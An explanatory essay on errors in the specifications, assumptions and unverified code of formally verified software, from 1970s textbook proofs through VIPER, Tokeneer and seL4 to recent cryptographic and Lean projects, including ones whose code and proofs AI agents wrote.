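# Specification Bugs in Formally Verified Software, and What They Predict for Specifications Written by Language Models

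## What a correctness proof establishes and what it takes for granted

Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise written statement of what it must do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing tries only some. Researchers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, distributed databases and cryptographic libraries, and some of this software is in everyday use. For example, Firefox and Linux run code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library (Bhargavan 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*).

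Bugs still turn up in verified software, but rarely in the logic that the proofs cover. Nearly all have been in the specification, in unverified code next to the verified code, or in assumptions about the underlying machine. That record matters more now that language models write verified software too. Ten AI agents produced both the code and the proofs for lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, according to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Language models also increasingly write the specifications that such proofs depend on.

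### Specification, implementation, proof and checker

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a logic or a specification language, of what a program must do and what it may assume about its environment. For a single routine, it usually consists of preconditions, which the input must meet, and postconditions, which the output must meet. The implementation is the program that runs. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification, and the proof checker is the software that accepts or rejects the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, a person or a model writes the steps and a small core program checks each one. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver searches for the proof.

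Most programmers already use specifications without thinking of them as such. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of a function `inc` declared to take an integer and return an integer. That declaration is a specification, and the compiler checks it automatically, but a version of `inc` that subtracts one would still pass the check.

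Whatever the tool, the theorem has the same form: if the trusted assumptions hold, every behaviour of the program is one that the specification allows. Write $A$ for the assumptions, $P$ for the program, and $S$ for the set of behaviours that the specification allows. Then the theorem is

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Behaviours}(P) \subseteq S.$$

Klein (2009) reported a theorem of this kind for seL4, a small operating-system kernel: the C code always follows the specification, provided that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

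What people wanted from the program appears nowhere in the formula. No step of the proof compares $S$ with anybody's wishes, and the two can come apart easily. The lean-zip theorem, taken alone, would hold just as well of a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. (lean-zip's proofs cover more than this one property.)

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it.

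A program that always returns the empty list meets a specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order. Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [ ], which has no neighbouring elements and therefore none in the wrong order. Any checker will accept the proof, which is a line or two long, even though the program is useless.

One fix is to also require the output to have the same members as the input. Returning the empty list for [3, 1, 2] now fails, because 3 is missing. But *Case Study*, a tutorial for the proof-oriented language F*, points out that this condition is still weak when numbers repeat. Given [2, 1, 2], a program may return [1, 2], which is in ascending order and has the same members but has lost one of the 2s.

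The condition that works is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring as often as before. *Sort*, a teaching text written in Coq, defines a sorting algorithm $f$ by exactly these two requirements:

$$\forall \ell:\ \mathrm{Permutation}(\ell, f(\ell)) \ \wedge\ \mathrm{sorted}(f(\ell)).$$

The program that always returns the empty list fails this condition for every input except the empty list, and the one that drops duplicates fails on [2, 1, 2]. For plain numbers, only one output per input can now pass. But the specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ascending one would also verify. For twenty different numbers, it might have to try about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements.

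In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications, many of which language models had translated from other languages. They inspected a random sample by hand and found a handful that allowed trivial solutions, like the toy ascending-order specification. They traced the fault partly to machine translation that lost information and partly to original specifications, written by people, that did not capture their plain-language descriptions.

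*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) distinguishes *full* postconditions, which accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one, from *partial* postconditions, which accept every correct output but also some incorrect ones. Its example of a partial postcondition is for a routine that should find the largest number in a list. The postcondition requires only that the result be in the list, so a routine that returns the smallest number also satisfies it.

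*Sort* argues that one cannot prove a specification is the right one, because it would have to be compared with an informal requirement in somebody's mind. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Heiser (2026) accepts this and adds that people can get closer by proving particular properties of the specification. *Sort* suggests writing the specification in two different ways and proving the two versions equivalent. Both methods catch slips but miss any requirement that nobody thought of.

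### What has to be right for the proof to mean anything

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system: the specification, the compiler, the proof tools, the operating system, the hardware, and the shim, which is the unverified code that connects verified code to the network, the disk or the users. Some projects publish this list, as seL4 does in *What the Proofs Assume*. Even a short list can include the parts that are hardest to get right. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a method that uses an existing test program to define correct behaviour, so nobody writes a separate specification. The method still assumes that the theorem statements capture what people meant by "correct", and that its model of the processor and of Linux matches the real ones.

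Individual theorems can also add assumptions, as hypotheses. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines these hypotheses for SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. One RISC-V jump instruction adds two numbers and then sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero, but SP1 left out the second step. The theorem about that instruction was still true, because it included the hypothesis that the sum was already divisible by four and so did not apply to the inputs where the missing step mattered. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the omission, and SP1 crashed on programs with such inputs.

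A verified system can go wrong in five places. The invented examples below all concern a verified program that moves money between bank accounts.

| Where the fault is | Invented example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect specification | The specification charges the fee to the recipient; the bank charges the sender. | The program people wanted would fail the proof. |
| Incomplete specification | The sender's balance must fall by the right amount; there is no condition on the recipient's. | The program people wanted would pass, and so would one they would reject. |
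| Shim | Unverified code behind the web form reads "1,500" as 1. | The verified code handled correctly what it received, but received the wrong thing from the project's own unverified code. |
| False trusted assumption | The proof relies on the disk keeping every record it has confirmed; a power cut wipes some. | All the project's code works as designed, but its surroundings do not behave as the proof requires. |
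| Verification tool | The checker skips files with a space in their name and reports success. | The verified code violates its specification although every assumption held. |

Diagnosing a real failure starts with checking whether the verified code violated its specification. If it did, either an assumption was false on that run or there was never a valid proof. If it did not, and the shim and the surroundings also behaved as the proof requires, the specification is at fault. The remaining step is to check whether the intended program would have met the specification.

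These categories can overlap. For years people trusted proofs of binary search that treated integers as unbounded, although machine integers can overflow. Computer Things classifies this as proving the wrong property but acknowledges that it could equally be called a false assumption. Shim faults are also hard to classify, because the developers of the verified code had to assume something about the shim. In practice, shim faults differ from false assumptions in that the team can fix its own shim but not, for example, a customer's disk.

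lean-zip supplies a case of each. The author of the blog post set an AI agent to attack the program with more than 105 million random and malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a tiny archive file could crash the program by claiming to hold several exabytes, because the code that reads archive headers had no theorems about it: a shim fault. It also found a memory overflow in the runtime library that every compiled Lean program depends on, which is a false trusted assumption.

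According to Computer Things, faults in proof checkers are by far the rarest of the five, but they do happen. In July 2026, a release of Lean (2026) fixed an error in the core checker that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another Lean bug with a bogus proof that the software marked as checked. Exploiting the July bug took deliberate trickery, so it is less of a concern when the author of a proof is honest.

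### Faults that nobody sees

A dormant specification bug is an error in the specification that the present code does not trigger, but that would let a future faulty version pass verification. Users run the program, not the specification, so the error has no observable effect while the code is correct. It matters when someone introduces a fault, for example by rewriting a routine for speed or deleting a check that looked redundant, and the proof still passes.

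Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that verified components seldom fail because a failure requires two matching mistakes: one in the code, and one in the specification or checker that lets that exact mistake through. Either mistake alone does no harm, so it can lie dormant. They showed that one such mistake existed by changing seven lines to disable a safeguard in a verified system and finding that the proof still passed.

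Incomplete specifications are harder to detect than incorrect ones. If a specification is incorrect and the code is right, the proof fails and someone looks for the reason. An incomplete specification requires less of the code, so the proof is easier. An incorrect specification can also go unnoticed, usually because nobody runs the proof. In libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, the specification of one decompression step used the wrong rounding constant from August 2024 until Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) exposed it in February 2026. The running code had the right constant. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but the build was set to accept that part without checking it.

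A theorem can also be vacuous, meaning that no execution satisfies its hypotheses. Because of a copying error, one hypothesis of SP1's theorem about a comparison instruction required a value to be 0 and another required the same value to be 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. The circuit itself was correct, and nothing ever failed. Alex Hicks found the error by having a language model list each theorem's goal and assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. By Gunton's final count, 51 of the 62 instructions that the developers had announced as verified had complete and correct proofs.

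One way to look for dormant bugs is to break the code deliberately and check whether it still verifies. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes the gaps this exposes as blind spots, where the altered code fails the ordinary tests but still verifies. The method needs another standard, here the tests, to establish that the altered code is wrong.

### What counts as a bug

People who argue about bugs in verified software often mean different things by "bug". Some mean only a violation of the specification. Others mean any behaviour that users did not want, and some critics also count errors in the specification that have not yet caused such behaviour.

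The libcrux dispute was about whether an error in a specification or proof counts as a bug in verified code. In February 2026, Bhargavan, of Cryspen, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. The same essay mentions two past errors in HACL*'s specifications. Symbolic Software replied with three bugs "in the verified code". Two were errors in the specification, where the running code was right, and the third was a false statement in a proof. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from the same firm, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

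lean-zip set off a smaller version of the same argument. When the computer scientist John Regehr described the blog post as someone taking verified code and finding real problems, Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the problems were in the parts that nobody had verified. Both descriptions fit the facts. The developers of the system that Fonseca and colleagues altered likewise agreed that their specification lacked the guarantee in question, and denied that this was a bug.

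If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the code cannot violate its specification. On the narrow reading, the bug count can therefore rise above zero only when a checker fails, an assumption turns out false, or someone calls code verified without having run the proof. The seL4 project's report of no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009 is good evidence that its proofs are sound and that its assumptions have mostly held. It is much weaker evidence that users got the kernel they expected. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* acknowledges this limit, answering "Yes, of course, and no, of course not" to the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs.

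The wide reading has the opposite defect, since it blames the proof for not establishing things nobody set out to prove. Symbolic Software's most serious complaint does not depend on either reading. Cryspen's documentation listed a module as fully verified even though the default build skipped its proof, and code whose proof nobody has checked is not verified in any sense. Otherwise, the same thirteen vulnerabilities count as zero, four or thirteen bugs in verified software, depending on the definition.

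## Errors in early specifications and proofs, from 1976 to the Tokeneer project

Researchers were finding specification errors in published proofs long before anyone verified an operating system. In the early 1970s, computer scientists promoted formal specification and program proof as remedies for unreliable software, and they taught both through short worked examples. Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz examined twelve of these examples in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* and reported something wrong or doubtful in each. The paper is included in Gerhart (1976), *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*.

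### Twelve published examples

The examples came from dissertations, textbooks and articles, some by leading figures such as Donald Knuth and Niklaus Wirth. Gerhart and Yelowitz put four under specifications, five under programs developed step by step from the requirements, and four under proofs, with one program, a text formatter, appearing in two groups. They said they grouped the examples this way for convenience, and they described two of the twelve as points of contention rather than definite errors. They noted the examples as they came across them in their ordinary reading, so the collection cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

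One specification came from King's 1969 dissertation on a mechanical program verifier. The program tests whether a number $A$ is prime. It should set $J$ to 0 if $A$ is prime and to 1 if it is not, and it uses a counter $I$ to try out divisors. The formal specification required this of the output:

$$[J=0 \Rightarrow \forall k\,(2 \le k < A \Rightarrow A \bmod k \neq 0)] \;\wedge\; [J=1 \Rightarrow A \bmod I = 0].$$

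In words, if $J$ is 0, then no number from 2 up to $A-1$ divides $A$, and if $J$ is 1, then $I$ divides $A$.

King's program is correct and meets this specification. But a program that just sets $J$ to 2 also meets it, since neither condition then applies. A program that sets both $I$ and $J$ to 1 can report 7 as composite and still pass, because 1 divides every integer. A program can also pass by overwriting $A$ with 1 and setting $J$ to 0, which leaves no possible divisors to rule out. The repaired specification requires $J$ to be 0 or 1, requires a divisor strictly between 1 and $A$ whenever $J$ is 1, and requires $A$ to keep its original value.

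The original specification was incomplete, but the error did no harm here because King's program was correct. One clue to the error was that the proof never needed the precondition that $A$ is at least 2. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that someone doing the proof by hand would probably notice this, but that people could miss it if a machine did the proof and nobody inspected it carefully.

A faulty proof in a textbook by McGowan and Kelly had a different cause, a false trusted assumption about the programming language. The textbook had offered the example as evidence that careful reasoning is a better guide to correctness than extensive testing. The program, written in PL/I, searches a table of $N$ entries for a key, continuing as long as $I$ is at most $N$ and entry $I$ differs from the key. If the key is missing, $I$ eventually reaches $N+1$. The proof assumes that the program then stops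 without looking at entry $N+1$, since the first condition has already failed, but PL/I did not guarantee this. When Gerhart and Yelowitz tried the program on an IBM mainframe in December 1975, it read past the end of the table and failed with every compiler except the optimizing one. A test with a missing key would have exposed the error.

One of the errors was Gerhart's own. A magic square is a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum, and Gerhart's 1972 dissertation proved that a program generates them. The specification left out the requirement that an $N \times N$ grid contain each whole number from 1 to $N^2$, so a program that fills the grid with zeros also satisfies it. Gerhart recalled becoming absorbed in the proof, which needed several results from number theory, and forgetting to finish the specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz saw the same tendency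 across the collection, with people working hard on the difficult parts and neglecting the parts that looked obvious.

One of the remedies Gerhart and Yelowitz proposed was the "absurd program test", in which the tester looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, ignoring the intended solution, and rejects the specification if that program is plainly not what anyone wanted. The test catches the prime and magic-square specifications, as well as the many sorting specifications that required only ascending order. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues were still finding formal specifications that fail it. Gerhart and Yelowitz also recommended ordinary testing alongside proof, after noticing that testing or working through an example by hand easily exposes three of the four errors in their "proved" programs.

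### A text formatter that experts kept getting wrong

The text formatter, from a 1969 paper by Peter Naur, takes words separated by blanks or new-line characters and rearranges them into lines. Naur gave three rules: break lines only where the input has a blank or new-line character, fit as much as possible on each line, and never exceed a maximum line length. These rules leave open whether two blanks in a row end one word or two, and how the text should end.

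Naur's program could print extra blanks and line breaks at the start, and it lost the last word of the text unless a blank or a new line followed it. Ralph London corrected one error and in 1971 published proofs of several properties of the corrected program, which still lost the last word. London had proved that the words the program prints are correct, but not that it prints all of them. Gerhart and Yelowitz blamed the loosely stated specification, which gave London no precise list of things to prove.

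John Goodenough and Gerhart returned to the problem in 1975. They found seven errors in Naur's program, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of Bertrand Meyer's later paper of the same title. They also wrote a longer and much more careful specification, still in English, but concluded that nobody could state the whole problem in English without some ambiguity or excessive length.

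Meyer (1985) chose their rewritten specification for study because it had been prepared carefully. He listed seven "sins" of specification writers, including *silence*, where the text omits a feature of the problem, and *ambiguity*, where the text allows more than one reading. He found six of the seven in the rewritten specification.

One ambiguity was the phrase "the point of the error". The rewritten text required the output to correspond to the input up to that point, but never defined it. Suppose that a line holds five characters and the input is "the elephant", whose second word is too long for any line. The text supports two readings. The program should print "the" and then "eleph" if the error occurs at the first letter that does not fit, but only "the" if the whole word is the error.

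Some of Meyer's other findings are more debatable. For example, he saw a contradiction because the text treats the input as both a sequence of characters and a sequence of words. A reader of the blog summary objected that the text is consistent, since it says only that the characters *can be viewed* as words.

Meyer's remedy was to specify the problem formally first, then use the lessons from doing so to write a short English description. A formula has only one meaning, so this removes the ambiguity. But whoever writes the formula has to choose a reading, and if users wanted the other one, the specification will be wrong but look precise. Formal notation does even less to prevent omissions, since King's prime specification was fully formal and still failed to limit $J$ to 0 and 1. Another reader of the summary worried about having two documents, because many people will work from the English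 one and ignore the mathematics.

### The VIPER chip and the word "verified"

In the 1980s the argument moved from textbook examples to a commercial product, the VIPER microprocessor, which was intended for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Its designers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of the British Ministry of Defence, planned from the start to have it formally verified. They described the chip at several levels of detail so that a proof could connect each level to the one above.

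Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge carried out the Viper proofs. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* reported a machine-generated proof that the top two levels agree. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* reviewed the state of the work in 1989.

| Level | What it describes | What Cohn had proved |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on memory and the visible registers | This was the specification for the proofs |
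| Major state level | The steps that carry out each instruction | It agrees with the top level for every type of instruction |
| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder and arithmetic unit, and the signals between them | How the model behaves under stated assumptions, but not that this agrees with the top level |
| Gate level | The circuit design | Nothing; one of the designers had checked it by simulation |

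Even the completed proof did not show that VIPER adds correctly, because it used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit at both levels. The top-level specification also omitted the real chip's ability to reset on an operator's command and to time out when memory fails. No proof against that specification could therefore rule out a faulty reset, even if it extended to the lowest level of the design.

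The proof work revealed fairly minor errors in the top-level specification and the major state model. The manufactured chips did not seem to have these errors, which Cohn thought was probably because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. If so, a flaw in those documents could have escaped the proof. Fabrication was already under way when Cohn began work on the major state level.

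Cohn also made a translation error. The designers had supplied the block model partly as diagrams, and Cohn's first formal version swapped the names of two lines. Cohn then used valid reasoning to derive plausible-looking results from the wrong model, and only noticed the swap later, during an unsystematic inspection.

Meanwhile, companies were using the proof to sell VIPER. One piece of promotional material promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. Another stated that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform". Cohn replied that a proof can only be about a description of a chip, not the physical chip, and that the gate-level statement could be called false. Cohn wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to state which levels the proof connected, which behaviours it left out and what it assumed. Cohn supported verification and argued for more research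 into it, but feared that the word "verified" would give false confidence to people running dangerous equipment. Symbolic Software's 2026 complaint about libcrux's documentation raises much the same concern.

### Tokeneer after its code became public

Tokeneer controls the door to a secure area. It reads a visitor's smart card, compares the visitor's fingerprint with the data on the card, and unlocks the door if the card is valid and the fingerprint matches. In 2003, Praxis, a British software company, rebuilt the core of the system's ID Station for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted to know whether rigorous methods could produce secure software at a reasonable cost. According to Thomas (2017), in the mailing-list exchange *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, the NSA never intended to put the result into operation.

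Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, described the project from inside the company. The team wrote a 100-page specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and 9,939 lines of core code in SPARK, a version of the Ada language that supports proof. It wrote another 3,697 lines of supporting code in ordinary Ada, without formal methods, to handle the connections to external devices. The whole project took 260 person-days. The team proved that the specification had the required security properties, that the design followed the specification, and that the core code was free of run-time errors, but it proved only some of the security properties for the code. According to the project page of AdaCore, the company behind today's SPARK tools, the team used tools to help with the proofs about the code and did the proofs about the specification and design by hand.

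The Engineer's *Praxis develops vault access system* reported that an American company tested the finished software and found no bugs. The NSA released the code in 2008, and outside readers soon had doubts. That October, *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* described a suspected logic error in the audit log code and invited corrections.

By 2011, Barnes counted five defects in the core software. Two were harmless in the code as it stood. The other three could have made the system insecure, and each had slipped through a different gap:

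- Newer versions of the tools would have caught one of them, with their strictest checks switched on.
- One violated a security property that the team had specified but had not proved for the code.
- A look at which lines of code the tests had exercised could have revealed the last.

So at least one of the serious defects was an error in the code, not the specification. The requirement had been stated, but nobody had proved that the code met it.

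In the 2017 exchange, Derek Jones cited a much higher count, from a 2010 paper that he said had found 20 new problems, half of which could lead to system failure. He did not say how many were in the core and how many in the supporting code, so this does not necessarily conflict with Barnes's five. Jones also suggested that few bugs had come to light because hardly anyone had used the software for real work. Thomas, whose company had built it, replied that it might be the most analysed code ever, since several academics had tried their own tools on it. Both points can be true, because analysis tools are good at finding code that breaks a stated rule but are much less likely than daily use to reveal that a rule is missing.

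The original Tokeneer specification left out a rule about the audit log. Praxis's developers had argued by hand that the total number of log entries equals 1,024 for each full file plus the entries in the current file. They left this rule out because it would have complicated other proofs. In *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014*, Moy added it to the part that the tools check. The same effort cut the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39, all of which people justified by hand. Moy also planted four security flaws in the code, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and the tools caught all four.

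One of AdaCore's own tutorials contains a deliberate fault that sets the entry count of the first log file to 10 whenever the system is writing to a different file. The tools report no error because the routine's specification allows the change. The relation that the developers argued by hand would not have caught the fault either, because that relation mentions only the current file.

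## Operating-system kernels and file systems: seL4, FSCQ and Arm's confidential computing firmware

Praxis proved only part of what Tokeneer's specification required of the code. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA and its partner universities proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel follows its full specification. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

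A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel. It handles memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves files, networking and nearly all device drivers to ordinary programs. A program can do only what its *capabilities* allow. A capability is a token, stored by the kernel, that gives the right to perform certain operations on one object. In 2009 the kernel consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

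### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail and used the proof assistant Isabelle to connect them. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe scheduling, the choice of which thread (running program) gets the processor next.

| Level | What it describes | Size | How it treats scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each operation does, without saying how | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Run any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
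| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms, translated automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 of Haskell | Search the queues from the highest priority down and run the first thread that is ready |
| C implementation | The code that runs | 8,700 lines of C, or 15,000 once translated into Isabelle | The same algorithm, with C pointers and arrays |

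The proof is a *refinement*: everything the more detailed description can do, the less detailed one also allows. The team first defined a relation $R$ that holds when a detailed state $s$ and an abstract state $\sigma$ describe the same situation. It then showed that every detailed step has a matching abstract step:

$$R(\sigma, s) \,\wedge\, s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \sigma'.\; \sigma \to \sigma' \,\wedge\, R(\sigma', s').$$

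For instance, the abstract specification allows any ready thread to be picked, so it allows the executable specification's choice of the ready thread with the highest priority. One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and a second shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Together they show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes or loops forever, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

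On its own, the abstract specification's scheduling rule does not guarantee that urgent work runs first. It would even accept a kernel that always ran the idle thread. The team left the policy open on purpose, and the second proof shows that the C code follows the priority scheme.

Writing the abstract specification took about four person-months. Designing and coding the kernel, including the Haskell prototype, took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools, libraries and other groundwork and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. The proof scripts had 200,000 lines in 2009, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million.

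Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that a linked list never loses its back links. The invariants also determine how much work it takes to re-verify the kernel after a change. The team took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and under a week to update the proof. Another change, to how programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants about capabilities. Re-verifying it took about a person-year.

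### What the proof exposed

Klein and colleagues counted the defects and changes at each stage.

| Stage | Defects and changes |
|---|---|
| Early use in student projects, and work to adapt the kernel to x86 processors | 16 defects in the C code |
| First proof: executable against abstract specification | About 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one; about half related to bugs in the algorithms or design |
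| Second proof: C code against executable specification | 144 more defects in the C code, and 54 changes to the code to make the proof easier |
| Specification changes prompted by the second proof | 44 to make the proof easier, and 34 to state limits that users should know about |

The second proof found nine times as many defects in the C code as earlier use had. The comparison is unfair to testing, because nobody designed the student projects to find bugs. But even in the executable specification, which the team had tested fairly well, simple typing errors made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs.

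The first proof mostly found reasoning errors, such as missing checks on user input and side effects that broke an invariant partway through an operation. The second mostly found slips, including typing errors and misreadings of the specification. On Arm processors, for instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code handled this correctly, but in one place it compared the result with NULL. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

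The first proof's figures suggest around 250 bug-related changes across both specifications. One design bug could have required a change in each, so the total is not a count of errors in the abstract specification.

All of these defects were found because two descriptions disagreed or an invariant failed. If both descriptions contain the same mistake and it breaks no invariant, the proof still succeeds. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic might say the code now has exactly the bugs that the specification has. They replied that the specification is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation and much easier to reason about, so people have a better chance of getting it right.

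### The reply that the kernel overwrote

In 2021 the seL4 developers fixed a mistake that appeared in both the code and the specification of PageGetAddress, an operation that returns the physical address of a page of memory. The kernel puts its answer to such requests in the program's *message registers*. It also fills in a *message-info register*, which records, among other things, the answer's length in words.

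Klein (2021), in *aspec*, a change to the specification dated 22 August, shows the old text and the new. The old specification described three steps:

1. Write the address into the message registers of the thread that made the request.
2. Set that thread's message-info register to the number of words written.
3. Return an empty list.

The third step caused the problem, because the returned list is supposed to contain the words of the kernel's reply. The operation had already built the answer itself, but it then returned an empty list. When the kernel sent its usual reply, it overwrote the message-info register with a description of an empty message. The address was still in place, but a program that checked the answer's length would have found zero words.

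The new specification returns a list containing the address, and the kernel's usual reply code handles the remaining steps. Klein made the same correction in four versions of the specification: two for 32-bit Arm, one for RISC-V and one for x86-64. The matching update to the proofs, *refine+crefine*, shows that the C function now also receives a flag indicating whether the program is waiting for a reply.

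Klein wrote in a note on the change that the old text "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C", which pull request 243 in the kernel's repository would fix. So the proof had been valid all along. The specification was incorrect rather than incomplete, because it prescribed the faulty steps and the old proof would have failed for the repaired kernel. The shipped kernel had the error too, since it behaved as specified.

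The repair reached users in version 13.0.0, released on 1 July 2024, almost three years after Klein corrected the specification. The release notes, seL4 (2024), list nine operations, including PageGetAddress, that no longer overwrite the message-info register. The fix appears under "Other Changes", separate from the security fixes.

Commenters in the Hacker News thread *The SeL4 Microkernel*, which links the kernel fix to pull request 453 in the proof repository, disagreed about what had failed. One called the fault memory corruption in a kernel that was supposed to be immune to it, and argued that if a bridge collapses, it makes no difference to the people on it that the builders followed the plans. Others replied that the code had obeyed its specification, and that the kernel had overwritten a user program's register without damaging its own memory.

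"Memory corruption" overstates the fault. Under the old specification, the kernel wrote only to the registers of the thread that made the request, where it is meant to put its answer, and did not touch other programs' data or the kernel's own. But the bridge comparison is fair from a user's point of view, because a program that relied on the stated length got a wrong answer from a verified kernel, and the proof did not prevent this.

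The PageGetAddress fault doesn't contradict the project's claim of no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, because that claim covers only whether the code matches its specification. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* does warn of possible "unexpected features in the specification". But its explanation of why an ordinary user might still meet a bug mentions only hardware bugs and unmet assumptions, and the PageGetAddress fault was neither.

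Klein and colleagues had defended abstract specifications in 2009 by arguing that they are easier to get right because they describe what happens without describing how. The old specification of this operation also fit this argument poorly. It listed register writes one after another, much as code would, so it could copy the code's mistake. The corrected version states the result in one line.

The seL4 project also guards against such errors by testing even verified code. Its developers say they do this partly to confirm that the interface does what they intended. A test that requested an address and checked the stated length of the reply would have exposed this fault.

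### What the proof still takes on trust

seL4's current list of assumptions names the parts of the system where faults can still occur.

| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors, are correct. They mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, and direct access to hardware. |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state. |
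| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. |
| Caches and address-translation buffers | The code that manages them is correct and does not affect how the kernel behaves. |
| Virtual memory | The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent while it runs. |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved. |
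| Timing channels | Nobody learns secrets from how long operations take. Only the confidentiality proof needs this. |

The verified seL4 kernel for 32-bit Arm has 12,100 lines of source code. Its proof rests on fewer assumptions than it did in 2009, when it also assumed that the compiler was correct. On supported Arm and RISC-V processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so users who choose the right compiler settings no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker.

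Virtual memory is on the list even though the team proved that the kernel meets a set of conditions under which its view of memory stays consistent. People drew up those conditions, and Isabelle could not check that none was missing. The project openly asks readers to trust that the set is complete.

The DMA assumption matters most to product developers, since network cards and disk controllers commonly write to memory directly. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel. The seL4 project says its proof applies to a system with these devices only if developers verify the drivers. Some processors have hardware that restricts where devices can write, but the seL4 configurations that use it are unverified.

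Some of the assumptions have turned out to be false. seL4 (2026), the notes for version 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, describes two faults that also reached verified configurations. In the more serious one, a program on a 32-bit Arm processor could crash the entire system:

1. The program maps a page of memory and the page table that the page depends on.
2. It unmaps the page table, so the page is no longer mapped, but it keeps its capability for the page.
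3. It uses that capability to ask the kernel to carry out a cache operation on the page.
4. The kernel does not check whether the page is still mapped, and the processor faults while running kernel code.

Every earlier version had this fault, except when configured to run as a hypervisor, which hosts other operating systems. Systems built with the two standard frameworks, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it.

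Under the 2009 theorem, the kernel could never crash if the assumptions held. One assumption was that cache operations have no effect on the kernel, which is true, according to the project's list, only "if they are used correctly". The proof did not require the kernel to use them correctly, and in this case the kernel did not. The fault therefore counts as a false trusted assumption, even though the fix was to add a missing check. A more detailed model of the cache could have made that check part of what the team had to prove.

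The second fault involved the PAR_EL1 register on Arm processors running the kernel as a hypervisor. The kernel did not properly separate the register's contents when switching between threads, so with the right timing, one guest system could change the value that another was about to read. The notes rate this as a limited compromise of integrity, the property that programs cannot modify data without permission. The fault is consistent with the project's report of no integrity defects in verified code, because the proof assumes that switching between threads works.

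The 2024 release notes list a similar fault in cache handling, which the proof leaves out. On some Arm processors, the kernel cleared a page of memory without writing the change all the way to main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. According to the notes, this breaks functional correctness in the sense that a cleared page may not yet look cleared.

The worst fault in the 2026 notes was in an unverified configuration and affected three releases. On x86-64 processors, it let a malicious guest system, working with the program that managed it, make the kernel run code of their choosing. The project also says it has found small defects in every class of unverified code in verified configurations, including boot code and code that relies on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

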